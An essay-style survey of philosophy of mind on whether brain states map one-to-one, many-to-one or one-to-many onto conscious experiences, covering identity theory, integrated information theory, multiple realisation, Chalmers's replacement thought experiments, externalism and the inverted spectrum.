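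Whether each experience has exactly one brain state depends on the stage of the visual system being considered. A light that flickers fast enough looks steady, although neurons in the retina still follow the flicker. A flickering light and a steady one can therefore look the same while producing different retinal states. A defender of the one-to-one view has to apply it to a later stage, where the difference has disappeared.

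Teller and Edward Pugh had already named this stage the "bridge locus" in 1983, defining it as the set of neurons whose activity is the immediate basis of visual perception. In passages quoted in Movshon's *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"* (2013), Teller and Pugh treat vision as a series of deterministic steps from one set of neurons to the next, with M\* mapping the states of the last set to percepts. They add that a particular activity pattern in these neurons is *necessary* for a particular percept, a condition Chalmers left out of his definition of an NCC. This condition makes the mapping one-to-one, provided that a "pattern" counts as a single state. Teller's 1984 wording is more permissive, since Z is a set of states and any one of them is enough for the percept.

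Movshon accepts that neuronal activity is the basis of perception but doubts that it has a compact bridge locus. Researchers knew of fewer than a third of the possible connections between areas of the visual cortex in 1991, but had found at least two thirds by 2012. With so many routes through the cortex, Movshon sees little reason to expect one stable map in one place. The strongest candidate is area MT, which responds to visual motion, but people sometimes see motion opposite to what its activity would predict. Percepts could still map one-to-one to the states of a large, scattered network, but this is harder to test because an experimenter would have to measure the whole network before saying that its state was the same on two occasions.

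### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, contains the most explicit one-to-one claim among current theories of consciousness. Its proponents hold that an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure. This structure consists of the causes and effects that a system's parts, alone and in combination, specify within the system, and the ways these causes and effects overlap. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, quoted in Humphrey's *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), writes of "a complete one-to-one mapping" between an experience, with all its distinctions and relations, and this structure.

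Suppose unit C switches on if and only if units A and B were both on a moment earlier. If C is on now, A and B must both have been on, and if C is off, at least one of them was off. C's present state therefore constrains the past, and it may also constrain what other units do next. Constraints like these go into the structure. They depend on how C would have behaved in other circumstances as well as on what it is doing now, so an observer needs to know the wiring, not just which units are on, to work them out.

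IIT's one-to-one claim relates experiences to cause-effect structures, and it does not extend to neurons. Two systems made of different materials could have the same cause-effect structure and therefore the same experience. IIT also has a rule for choosing the level of detail at which to describe a system, and differences below that level need not change the structure. The mapping from physical systems to experiences can therefore be many-to-one.

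Recordings of neural activity alone could suggest a one-to-many relation between activity and experience. For example, two brains could have the same neurons firing and the same neurons silent, except that in one of them a drug has made some of the silent neurons unable to fire. Their activity matches, but their cause-effect structures differ, so according to IIT their experiences may differ too. This does not violate supervenience, because the brains differ physically in what their neurons can do.

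Humphrey, a psychologist, thinks that IIT and other identity theories try to explain the wrong thing. In his view, sensations are ideas that the brain uses to represent what is happening at the sense organs, and an idea need not share the properties of whatever carries it. Nothing in the printed text of *Moby Dick*, for example, is white or whale-like. This is an objection to anyone who expects to find redness in brain tissue, but Place made much the same point about the green after-image while defending identity. The comparison also doesn't settle how many brain states correspond to each experience. If it supports any mapping, it is many-to-one, since readers can get the same story from a hardback, a paperback or a recording.

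### Reasons for the view

Smart's main argument was simplicity. If every experience went with a brain process but was something over and above it, science would need many laws linking the two, in addition to the ordinary laws of physics, and the experiences would do nothing further. Feigl called such laws "nomological danglers" because they hang off the rest of science without supporting any of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* describes how Feigl removed them by treating the two terms of each correlation as two names for one thing. If lightning is an electrical discharge, no law has to explain why the two always occur together.

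Simplicity is a reason to identify an experience with a brain process only if the two are already correlated one-to-one. If the same experience of red occurred with ten unrelated brain processes, identifying it with one of them would leave the other nine correlations unexplained. The argument from simplicity therefore supports interpreting a one-to-one mapping as identity, but it gives very little reason to expect such a mapping.

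Another argument comes from mental causation. Pain seems to make people wince, which is a physical event. If every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, then either the pain is part of that physical cause, or the wince has two separate sufficient causes, or the pain does nothing. The first option is the most attractive. David Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, reaches a similar conclusion by defining experiences through their typical causes and effects. If physical phenomena have only physical explanations, then whatever has the causes and effects of pain must be a physical state, and that state is pain.

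This is probably the best reason to think that experiences are physical. But the argument about the wince applies to one wince at a time, so tomorrow's pain could be a different kind of brain event with the same effect. The argument therefore supports token identity, whereas a one-to-one mapping needs type identity. The argument from multiple realisation starts from this difference.

In *Neurocentrist identity theory and neuro-phenomenal typing*, Marvan and Polák (2022) defend type identity by arguing that kinds of experience closely match kinds of neural response. They were replying to Riccardo Manzotti, who identifies experiences with objects in the outside world. Blue surfaces reflect light more like green ones than purple ones, yet blue looks more like purple. Activity patterns in V4, an area of the visual cortex, match how the colours look. Marvan and Polák also cite a honeybee study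 in which the distances between neural responses to 16 odours predicted which odours the bees treated as similar, and the bees' behaviour also predicted those distances.

In Marvan and Polák's pain example, Robert Coghill and colleagues gave the same painful stimulus to people with different sensitivities to pain. Three regions of the cortex became active more often and more strongly in the more sensitive people. This is good evidence that different pains have different brain states, but a many-to-one mapping predicts that too. The honeybee result comes closer to supporting a one-to-one mapping, because it lets researchers infer brain activity from behaviour. But a correlation between distances is compatible with many small neural differences that make no difference to the animal, and nobody knows whether a bee's behaviour reflects any experience. Marvan and Polák acknowledge that a close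 match cannot prove identity.

*Towards a Physical Theory of Subjective Mental States* (Lee, 2007) assumes that if experiences correlate with physical states at all, there must be a function from experiences to physical states, which would give each experience exactly one physical state. Correlation does not imply this. Temperature depends lawfully on the motion of molecules, but many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, so no function leads from a temperature back to a single arrangement.

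### Brain states that never recur

The strongest objection to the one-to-one view is that a detailed brain state almost never occurs twice. The 100 neurons in the earlier example have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns. If all the patterns were equally likely and a new one appeared every millisecond, the chance of any pattern appearing twice in 80 years would be about 1 in 400,000. Real neurons produce some patterns far more often than others, so a group of 100 does repeat itself. A whole human brain is much less likely to repeat a state, because it has about 86 billion neurons, their activity is noisy, and learning keeps changing the connections between them. If each experience had exactly one brain state at this level of detail, people would almost never have the same experience twice.

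William James accepted that conclusion in 1890. He reasoned that every change in the brain, however small, brings an equal change in feeling. An identical sensation could therefore recur only in an unmodified brain, which he considered physiologically impossible. No experiment can easily refute this, because a person who says that today's red looks the same as yesterday's may have missed a tiny difference or forgotten yesterday's shade. But these limits of perception and memory also prevent anyone from confirming James's claim. The claim also implies that one extra neuron firing anywhere in the brain changes what a person feels, so its defenders have to suppose that experience is full of differences that the person cannot detect.

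Most identity theorists answer instead that the identity holds between types. No two flashes of lightning follow the same path or involve the same electrons, but all are electrical discharges. Likewise, two brain states could differ in billions of details and still be instances of the one type that is seeing red. Köhler's preference for large-scale processes and IIT's cause-effect structures allow the same answer. On this view, types of brain state map one-to-one to types of experience, and detailed brain states map many-to-one to them.

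This answer is trivially true if the theorist may define the types in any way. Treating each of Atmanspacher and beim Graben's experience-based cells as a type turns a many-to-one mapping into a one-to-one mapping. "The type of brain state people are in when they see red" then corresponds to exactly one experience, and no measurement could show otherwise. For the identity to be a discovery, as it was with lightning, someone has to describe the type in physical terms, such as a pattern of firing rates across certain neurons, without mentioning red. The description would have to fit every brain state in which a person sees that red and no brain state in which they see anything else.

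## The view that many brain states can give the same experience

The philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), argued that identity theorists were unlikely to find a single physical description for each type of mental state. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for cases where one mental state occurs in physically different ways, and they call the physical states its realisers. If experiences have several realisers, the mapping from brain states to experiences is many-to-one even after researchers group detailed brain states into physical types.

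### Putnam's argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument in roughly this form:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realise at least some kinds of mental state.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realise a kind of mental state, then it is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one physical kind.

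The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 2 depends on the transitivity of identity, and most of Putnam's discussion supports premise 1.

Putnam argued that anyone who identifies pain with a brain state must specify a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in whenever they feel pain. Any extraterrestrial that feels pain would also have to be in that state, and no physically possible creature that cannot feel pain could ever be in it. Identity theorists made the same kind of claim about every psychological state, so one exception would refute their theory. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some state, such as hunger, has different physical correlates in a mammal and an octopus.

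This is a prediction about future evidence. Putnam admitted that unrelated animals might have evolved the same correlate of pain, just as octopuses and mammals evolved eyes with almost the same structure from different kinds of cells. The hunger example is also weaker evidence about experience than about psychology, because people call an octopus hungry based on its behavior, and its hunger might feel quite different from a person's. In that case two brain states would go with two experiences, and the example would not support a many-to-one mapping.

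### Functionalism

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. Injury causes pain, for example, and pain causes a desire for relief and attempts to protect the injured part. For them, any internal state with these causes and effects is pain, whatever it is made of.

Putnam described functional states with a machine table. For each combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of each next state and each output. Here is a very simple one:

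| Present state | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | no damage | S1 | carry on |
| S1 | damage | S2 | pull away |
| S2 | no damage | S1 (probability 0.2) or S2 (0.8) | guard the limb |
| S2 | damage | S2 | pull away |

The table doesn't specify what S1 and S2 physically are. S2 could be a pattern of firing neurons or the position of a valve, as long as damage causes it and it usually lasts for a while afterwards. A system this simple presumably feels nothing. Putnam thought a creature capable of pain would also need something like preferences, the ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage. He added that it must not divide into parts that each have this kind of organisation, so a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain.

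If experience depends only on functional organisation, we should expect different brain states to be able to give the same experience. In the earlier four-state example, a machine table written in terms of the groups A and B would treat states 1 and 2 as one state. Another system, with a hundred detailed states, could have the same table.

Putnam also argued that similar behaviour in two animals is some evidence that their functional organisation is similar, but much weaker evidence that their physical details are. He later used multiple realisation to argue against functionalism, claiming that the same mental state can occur in systems that are in different computational states.

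### One brain, different people, different species and machines

The claim that many brain states can give the same experience might be true across species but false within a single person, or the reverse. Putnam's octopus example concerns differences between species. The philosopher Terence Horgan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggested that multiple realisation "might well begin at home", in one individual and even at a single moment, given the structure of that person's nervous system. Ronald Endicott pointed to plasticity, the brain's ability to reassign functions after injury or during development. Critics reply that a function usually works less well after it moves to new tissue, so it may not be quite the same function.

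Brain scans sometimes show different areas active in different people doing the same task. Carrie Figdor connects these results with degeneracy, biologists' term for structurally different parts doing the same job. People doing the same task may not have the same experience, so such studies need to check separately what each person felt or saw.

In 1969, David Lewis offered identity theorists a compromise. Pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can be 61 one week and 03 the next without contradiction. Jaegwon Kim later defended "local reductions" of this kind, which keep a one-to-one mapping within each type of nervous system but allow a many-to-one mapping across types. The compromise is less attractive if different physical states can produce the same experience within one person. Identity theorists would then need a separate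 identity for each person at each time, and would lose the general laws they wanted.

Nobody has established that a non-biological system feels pain, so at this scale the claim is about what is possible. Some philosophers treat this version as the easiest to defend, because a conscious robot is easy to imagine. In *Evidence and Modality*, the philosophers Polger and Shapiro object that claims about possibility need evidence too. They argue that a lack of actual cases of multiple realisation should make it harder to show that it is possible.

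### Two systems that each suffice for pain

The standard definition of an NCC allows for multiple realisation within one person. In an example from Chalmers, two systems, M and N, each have a state sufficient for pain. Each system is "on" when it is in that state and "off" otherwise. If nothing else produces pain, the person is in pain in three of the four possible combinations (only M on, only N on, or both on) and not in pain when both are off.

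M's "on" state is a correlate of pain, but M is not a correlate of the family of pain and no pain. When M is off, the person may or may not be in pain, depending on N. Determining whether the person is in pain therefore requires knowing the states of both M and N.

Chalmers thinks only experiments can show how many correlates a conscious state has. His definition permits a pair like M and N but gives no reason to think such a pair exists. A defender of the one-to-one view could reply that the two pains would feel slightly different, or that the "on" states of M and N share some physical feature, which would be the real correlate.

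### Bechtel and Mundale on grain

Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that multiple realisation seems common because philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely. They made the same case in a 1997 conference paper with the same main title, starting from how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Putnam wrote about physical-chemical states of the brain, but neuroscientists usually work with activity in a particular area. They find the borders of these areas by comparing species and looking for clues to function.

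Korbinian Brodmann, who published his map of the brain in 1909, studied 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave corresponding areas the same numbers. Daniel Felleman and David van Essen later distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque monkey, partly by their connections and by how each area represents the visual field. Researchers use these findings from monkeys to study human vision, and average brain scans across people. Bechtel and Mundale think these methods could hardly succeed if different species, or different people, realised the same functions in very different ways.

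Bechtel and Mundale argue that philosophers who compare a human with an octopus describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. To count both animals as hungry, a philosopher has to ignore differences in what they eat and how they look for it, but the same philosopher then describes their brains in enough detail to show that they differ. Bechtel and Mundale recommend using the same grain for mental states and brain states, and they argue that the mapping is then one-to-one. On a coarse description, the two animals share both a mental state and a brain state, while on a fine description they differ in both.

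They add that two states can be judged the same or different only for a particular purpose. The hunger of a human and an octopus may count as the same for predicting whether each will look for food, but not for predicting what each will eat. A fair comparison uses the same purpose to classify both mental states and brain states.

Defenders of multiple realisation point out that Brodmann's species were all mammals, which inherited much of their brain structure from a common ancestor. *Testing Multiple Readability* argues that the relevant evidence is similar traits that evolved independently, not inherited similarities. *Brain lesions and multiple realization* adds that a function can have one location but several realisations, since the same area might perform it in different ways.

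It is also unclear what it means to describe minds and brains at the same grain. *What is “the grain problem”?* points out that vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision form a series from coarse to fine, but finds no obvious matching series for the brain. If a person has two experiences of red that are exactly alike, no finer description of the experiences can separate them, but a finer description of the brain can, down to the positions of single ions. Bechtel and Mundale expect that when different brain activity seems to make no mental difference, researchers have usually described the mental state too coarsely. Extended to every neural difference, their claim would become James's view that any change in the brain changes what a person feels. Describing both at the same grain removes some apparent cases of multiple realisation, but it cannot guarantee a one-to-one mapping.

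### Polger and Shapiro's conditions

In 2016 Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, tried to say exactly which differences count. For As and Bs to be different realisers of the same kind, they require that:

- one science or model classifies As and Bs as the same kind;
- another classifies them as different kinds;
- the features that make them different in the second classification are among those that make them the same in the first;
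- the differences are distinct from ordinary variation among individuals of the shared kind.

Corkscrews illustrate the conditions. A waiter's corkscrew has one hinged lever, while another type has two. Both pull out corks, but by different mechanisms, so they are different realisers of a corkscrew. Two waiter's corkscrews with different-coloured handles fail the third condition, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. If one handle is slightly longer than the other, the difference affects how the corkscrew works, but it is only individual variation, so the pair fails the fourth condition.

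Many well-known examples fail these conditions too. In one experiment, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of developing ferrets to the auditory cortex. The ferrets could still see, which suggested that auditory cortex could realise vision, but they were worse than normal ferrets at telling visual patterns apart. According to Levin's (2016) review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, Polger and Shapiro also report that the more the cells in the animals' auditory cortex had rearranged themselves to resemble visual cortex, the closer their vision was to normal. Differences in the brain therefore matched differences in sight, so this was not a case of the same vision with a different realiser.

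Colour vision is a harder case to decide. People with normal colour vision differ in the light-sensitive pigments of their cones, the retinal cells that respond to colour. Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett count this as multiple realisation, whereas Polger and Shapiro count it as individual variation. Polger and Shapiro accept that multiple realisation sometimes occurs, but argue that it is too rare to support functionalism over the identity theory.

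Polger and Shapiro's conditions for multiple realisation pick out differences that would threaten the identity theory, but a many-to-one mapping requires much less. If one extra neuron fires and the person's experience stays exactly the same, then two detailed brain states go with one experience. Polger and Shapiro would not call this multiple realisation, just as they would not if two corkscrews differed only in the colour of their handles. So they could be right that multiple realisation is rare even if nearly every experience corresponds to an enormous number of detailed brain states.

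Functionalists can also question the conditions. Living systems often keep a function steady while their parts change, and Mazviita Chirimuuta suspects that the fourth condition would exclude many such cases. Aizawa points to differences that compensate for each other. In an electrical circuit, for example, 2 amperes through 3 ohms and 3 amperes through 2 ohms both give 6 volts. If neurons compensate similarly, physically different states could produce exactly the same result.

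Levin finds the conditions plausible but worries that Polger and Shapiro make identity too easy to establish. They suggest that a silicon mind might have parts relevantly like those of a human brain. If this likeness is a matter of what the parts do, the supposed physical type is hard to distinguish from a functional one.

### Kim on disjunctive kinds

An identity theorist could try to save the theory by defining pain as "the mammal state or the octopus state" and calling this combination a single physical state. Putnam dismissed the move as ad hoc. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argued that pain has the same problem as jade, which is either of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample tested so far has been jadeite, the results don't support a law about all jade, because no nephrite has been tested.

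Kim reasoned that an instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it, and that sciences sort things into kinds by their causal powers. If the states that realise pain in humans and octopuses have different causal powers, then human pain and octopus pain are different scientific kinds, and no single science of pain covers both.

Functionalists answer that people can make good predictions without knowing the realiser. In an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, an American pedestrian sees a car crash, goes to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian saw and wants can predict that the next digit will be 1. A description of neurons and muscles would miss this pattern, because people learn the emergency number and recognise emergencies in many physically different ways. Lawrence Shapiro calls generalisations across very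 different realisers "numbingly dull", like the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. *Emergence Unscathed* accepts that higher-level kinds have many realisers but rejects Kim's conclusion that this disqualifies them from science.

This dispute does not affect the many-to-one mapping, because Kim argues from the assumption that pain has several realisers. If an octopus and a person felt exactly the same pain, they would share a phenomenal state even if no single science could explain both cases.

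### Replacing neurons one by one

Functionalism explains how many brain states can give the same experience only if functional organisation fixes experience. Chalmers (1995) defends this claim with two thought experiments in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. His principle of organisational invariance is that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation, in corresponding states, have exactly the same kind of experience. The organisation must be fine-grained enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks a neuron-level description is probably enough.

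Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon duplicate of a conscious person feels nothing. Surgeons could turn the person into the duplicate by replacing neurons one at a time with chips that respond to inputs in the same way. The person's experience would then either vanish suddenly or fade along the way. Chalmers argues that a sudden loss, caused by replacing one particular neuron, would be arbitrary and unlike any known law of nature. If experience faded instead,
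someone halfway through the replacements, whom he calls Joe, could watch a basketball game and insist that the players' uniforms were bright red and yellow while experiencing only a pale pink. Joe would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. Chalmers considers this so implausible that he concludes that experience would not fade and that the silicon duplicate would be conscious.

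The second argument concerns a duplicate that sees blue where the person sees red. Between the two there must be a pair of systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable steps could not lead from red to blue. Surgeons install the silicon circuit that makes the difference as a backup in the first system's head, with a switch. Each flip of the switch changes how an apple looks from red to blue or back, but the person notices nothing, because the functional organisation stays the same. Chalmers finds these "dancing" qualia even harder to accept than fading ones. He adds that molecules in ordinary neurons change constantly while the neurons' functions stay the same, so if the material mattered, our own experiences might be changing all the time without our knowledge.

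Even if the arguments succeed, they apply only to systems with the same fine-grained organisation. They do not show that an octopus could share a person's pain, or that two differently organised states of one brain could produce the same experience of red. Chalmers also leaves open that very small differences in experienced colour might depend on the material, since a person would not notice them. Mogensen observes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with non-biological consciousness being impossible, because the laws of nature may prevent other materials from having the right organisation.

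Mogensen resists the fading argument partly by appealing to vagueness. Some systems in the series may be borderline cases of consciousness, just as some piles of sand are borderline cases of a heap. If experience stays rich until those cases begin, then no system is both definitely conscious and badly wrong about its experience, as Joe is meant to be. This reply does not help with the switch between red and blue, because both experiences are definite.

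*Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) argues that the second argument has a gap that cannot be closed. The most serious weakness seems to be the assumption that an attentive, rational person would notice a large change in experience. The evidence for this comes from cases where brain processing also changes, as when a light turns from red to blue. Flipping Chalmers's switch leaves the relevant organisation unchanged, so the person must report no difference whether or not the experience has changed. Chalmers accepts that we know the report in advance, but thinks the report would still be hard to dispute. However, someone who believes that experience depends on biological material expects the same report, so it cannot count against that belief. The thought experiment gives a reason to doubt the belief by showing that it has a strange consequence, but does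 not test it independently.

### What each side predicts

Evidence from living brains can do more, provided that identity theorists describe their physical types before they see the results.

| Test | If each experience has one physical type | If an experience can have several physical types |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the brain repeatedly during closely matched experiences | The same physical pattern is present each time | No single pattern is present every time |
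| Silence one of two systems that might each suffice | The experience changes or stops if that system was carrying it | The experience can continue unchanged because the other system suffices |
| Follow recovery after brain injury | An experience fully returns only if the new tissue works like the old | It can fully return although the new tissue works differently |
| Compare animals that evolved pain separately | They share a physical mechanism or feel different pains | They can feel the same pain through different mechanisms |

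The animal comparison is the hardest, because researchers would have to know that an octopus and a person feel the same pain. Silencing a system is more practical in people, who can describe what they feel, but one result would not be enough. If pain continues when M is silent, M may have played no part in it. Researchers would also need to find that pain continues when only N is silent, that it stops when both are, and that the person cannot tell the pain felt without M from the pain felt without N.

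## The view that one brain state can go with different experiences

In a one-to-many relation, the same brain state goes with an experience of red on one occasion and green on another, as state 2 does in the table of six brain states. Whether this ever happens depends on what counts as the same state, and the claim that it happens can mean three different things.

| What is the same on both occasions | What may differ besides the experience | Can experience still supervene on the physical? |
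|---|---|---|
| The reading on an instrument | Details of the brain that the instrument misses | Yes |
| The core brain process | The rest of the brain, the body or the surroundings | Yes |
| The total physical state | Nothing physical | No |

The claim about instruments is clearly true. For example, an instrument that only counts active neurons gives the same reading for red and green if each colour goes with a different set of 50 neurons. The other two claims are more controversial.

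### When the rest of the brain differs

Unilateral neglect, which often follows damage to the right parietal lobe, leaves patients unaware of things on their left. Hohwy (2007) points out in *The Search for Neural Correlates of Consciousness* that the fusiform face area may still respond to a face on that side, although the patient reports no face. Activity in this area seems to accompany seeing a face in some people but not in others.

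Chalmers's definition allows for this because it excludes cases of brain damage. If the experience also varies in healthy brains while the proposed correlate stays the same, a researcher can enlarge the correlate to include whatever else makes the difference, but this makes it less specific. Chalmers expects that a correlate large enough to suffice under all conditions would be far larger than any that neuroscientists currently propose.

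### Noë and Thompson on matching content

For the contents of consciousness, Chalmers also requires that what a neural state represents match what the person experiences. In *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?*, the philosophers Noë and Thompson (2004) argue that no known neural state meets this condition and that probably none could.

Noë and Thompson distinguish matching from mere agreement. A photograph of birds in a blue sky agrees with a sentence that describes the scene, but their contents don't match, because the photograph also shows the exact shade of blue and where each bird is. Noë and Thompson think experiments on binocular rivalry have found only agreement. In these experiments, some neurons in a monkey's temporal cortex fire when the monkey signals that it sees a butterfly, and almost stop when it signals that it sees the sunburst shown to its other eye.

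Researchers usually work out what such a neuron represents from its receptive field, the region of space in which a suitable stimulus makes it fire. A neuron might represent a vertical line, but a person who sees a vertical line sees it against a background and in some position relative to their own body. People also experience more than they strictly see. A cat behind a picket fence looks like a whole cat, which Noë and Thompson attribute to the viewer's implicit understanding that moving their head would bring the hidden parts into view.

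A neuron has no fixed content either, so the same firing in one cell could represent different things in different settings. Posture, sounds and attention all affect how visual neurons respond. In the rivalry experiments, some cells responded more strongly to one direction of motion or one orientation when the monkey had to tell these apart, but showed no such difference when it only had to stare at a spot.

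None of this shows that one brain state can go with different experiences. A neural state could fix an experience without sharing its content, just as a barcode picks out one product without depicting it. Noë and Thompson (2004) grant in their reply to critics, *Sorting Out the Neural Basis of Consciousness*, that a neural state could be sufficient for an experience without matching it. Their argument about content therefore challenges Chalmers's extra condition, but the mapping from brain states to experiences could still be a function.

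Critics have also defended the condition. Jakob Hohwy and Chris Frith objected that, by such a strict standard, only another photograph could match a photograph, and suggested that researchers look for partial agreements and build on them. Noë and Thompson call the objection fair, but answer that a collection of partial agreements would not explain why the neural activity is sufficient for the experience. In *Have Noë and Thompson Cast Doubt on the Neural Correlates of Consciousness Programme?*, McLaughlin and Bartlett (2004) reconstruct each of Noë and Thompson's arguments in the form "if the contents match, then some claim Q is true; Q is false; so the contents do not match". They contend that Noë and Thompson never supply a Q that makes both premises true.

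Chalmers had already given a reason to expect a match. What people experience is roughly what they can report and use to control their behaviour, so some system in the brain must represent it, at least at an abstract level. Noë and Thompson reply that this argument wrongly assumes that what is available to a person is also available to a part of the brain. They are right that the two differ and that only evidence can connect them, but Chalmers's expectation remains a hypothesis that experiments could support.

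### When the body or the surroundings differ

Noë and Thompson also doubt that neural activity is sufficient for experience. The philosopher John Searle gave a mild version of this doubt in a commentary on their paper, arguing that a person must already be conscious to see anything, so the activity specific to one sight cannot be enough by itself. Adding "the person is awake" to the background conditions would answer this objection.

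Noë and Thompson go further and think of seeing as an activity that takes time and involves the eyes, the body and the surroundings, rather than as a series of snapshots in the brain. If they are right, the same neural activity might go with different experiences when the body or the surroundings differ.

Their example is seeing a dagger. If some neural activity is sufficient for that experience, producing the activity with no dagger present must give an experience exactly like it. Some philosophers deny that seeing and hallucinating ever have an experience in common. Noë and Thompson borrow a point from J. L. Austin, that someone may take a Vermeer for a Rembrandt although the two paintings look different. Likewise, being unable to tell a hallucination from a real sight doesn't prove that the experiences are the same, though it gives no reason to think they differ either. Noë and Thompson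 say they never meant to prove that experience depends on more than the brain, only that researchers looking for NCCs assume that it doesn't. They regard the question as empirical and still open.

A more developed argument starts from content externalism, the view that what a mental state represents depends partly on the person's surroundings. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid that looks and tastes like water is a different substance. When a person on Earth believes that water is wet, their duplicate on Twin Earth has a belief about the other liquid, even though nothing inside their heads accounts for the difference. Donald Davidson compared such states to sunburn, which is on the skin but counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it.

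So far this concerns beliefs. To extend it to experience, a philosopher needs representationalism, the view that what an experience is like consists in what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* shows that the following claims cannot all be true:

- What an experience represents depends partly on the surroundings.
- What an experience is like consists in what it represents.
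- What an experience is like depends only on what is inside the person.

Fred Dretske, Michael Tye and William Lycan give up the last claim. On their view, two people with identical brains could have different experiences.

Ned Block imagines a planet called Inverted Earth, where everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart on Earth. The sky is yellow, the grass is red, and the inhabitants use "blue" to mean yellow. A traveller from Earth wears lenses that invert colours, so the sky looks the same as it did at home and the traveller's brain responds to it in the same way. Block argues that after enough time, perhaps 50 years, the traveller's words and experiences come to represent the local colours, so the brain state that used to represent blue when the traveller looked at the sky now represents yellow.

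A representationalist who accepts this has to say that the traveller's experience of the sky has changed too, although the brain state is the same and the traveller has noticed nothing. Block concludes instead that the experience stays the same and that representationalism is false.

Another reply is to distinguish wide content, which depends on the surroundings, from narrow content, which internal duplicates share. The twins' beliefs are about different liquids, but both twins think of their liquid as the clear, drinkable one around them. If what an experience is like goes with its narrow content, the brain state can determine the experience, and Block's traveller sees the same blue throughout. Chalmers is among those who deny that the relevant content depends on the surroundings. Defenders of this reply still have to say what the narrow content of an experience of blue is without mentioning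 blue objects or naming the experience again.

An externalist can instead add the surroundings and the person's past to the background conditions. Chalmers notes that brain states could still correlate with experiences in ordinary cases even if externalism about experience is true. All participants in brain-scanning experiments grew up on Earth, so externalism makes little practical difference to those experiments. But if externalism is true, the brain state doesn't fix the experience by itself. Experience can still supervene on the physical if the physical state includes the surroundings and the past.

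### The inverted spectrum

Denying supervenience altogether means claiming that experience can differ when nothing physical does. The usual argument for this claim grew out of a suggestion John Locke made in 1689. He supposed that a violet might produce in one person the experience that a marigold produces in another. Both people would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so neither would ever discover the difference.

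Locke's own version is compatible with supervenience, because he attributed the swap to "the different Structure of our Organs". Smaller differences in how people see colour do occur. In a 1968 study of 50 people, the wavelength that looked green with no hint of blue or yellow ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. Physical differences in the lenses and pigments of people's eyes help to explain this range.

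Opponents of physicalism, the view that everything mental is ultimately physical, remove the physical difference from Locke's story. Their argument runs:

1. There could be two people who are alike in every physical respect, both looking at a tomato, one of whom has the experience that the other has when looking at a cucumber.
2. If a person's total physical state fixed their experience as a matter of logical necessity, there could not be two such people.
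3. So the total physical state does not fix experience as a matter of logical necessity.

The conclusion follows, so the dispute is about the first premise. Its defenders say they can describe such a pair without contradicting themselves, although asymmetries among the colours complicate the details. Critics answer that a coherent description may still describe something impossible. Someone who knows no chemistry can coherently suppose that gold has an atomic number other than 79, but nothing with a different atomic number could be gold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if coherence were enough, nobody would need the inverted spectrum, because a story about a physical duplicate with no experience at all would refute physicalism more simply.

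On a dualist reading, the first premise is true because experience is a further feature of the world, which the laws of nature connect to physical states. If those laws had been different, the same physical state could have gone with an experience of green instead of red. The inversion is therefore logically possible, meaning it involves no contradiction. To be naturally possible, it would also have to be consistent with the actual laws of nature. A signal that travels faster than light is logically possible but, as far as physicists know, not naturally possible.

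Chalmers accepts the inversion only as a logical possibility. He thinks it almost certain that, under the actual laws of nature, anyone in his brain state would have the same sort of experience as he does. He compares this to physics, where being able to make sense of a world without relativity does not refute Einstein. He therefore denies that experience supervenes logically on the physical, but accepts that it supervenes by natural law. On this view, the actual mapping from total physical states to experiences is still a function. A dualist of this kind and a physicalist can expect the same result from every experiment.

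It would take a more radical view to allow the same total physical state to go with different experiences in the actual world. Chalmers mentions dualists such as the neuroscientist John Eccles, who hold that experience does not depend systematically on the state of the brain. The laws connecting physical states to experiences could also involve chance, so that a certain total state gives an experience of red 90% of the time and green 10% of the time.

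### When splitting a group helps

Suppose a group G of total physical states contains one state in which a person sees red and another in which they see green. We can try to remove this clash by splitting G into smaller groups.

If the total physical state fixes the experience, splitting always works:

1. Each state x in G goes with exactly one experience, f(x). If the person sees no colour, we count that as one of the options.
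2. For each experience e, let Gₑ be the set of states x in G for which f(x) = e.
3. Every state in G belongs to exactly one of these smaller groups, because it goes with exactly one experience.
4. All the states in Gₑ go with e, so the clash has gone.

If the total physical state does not fix the experience, splitting cannot always work:

1. At least one total state x goes with different experiences on different occasions, say red and green.
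2. However we divide the states, x belongs to exactly one group.
3. That group goes with both red and green, even if x is its only member.

The earlier table of six brain states illustrates both results, if we treat the six as total states. In the many-to-one column, the group {2, 3} goes with both red and green, and splitting it into {2} and {3} removes the clash. In the one-to-many column, state 2 by itself goes with both colours, and the clash can't be removed because a total state can't be split further.

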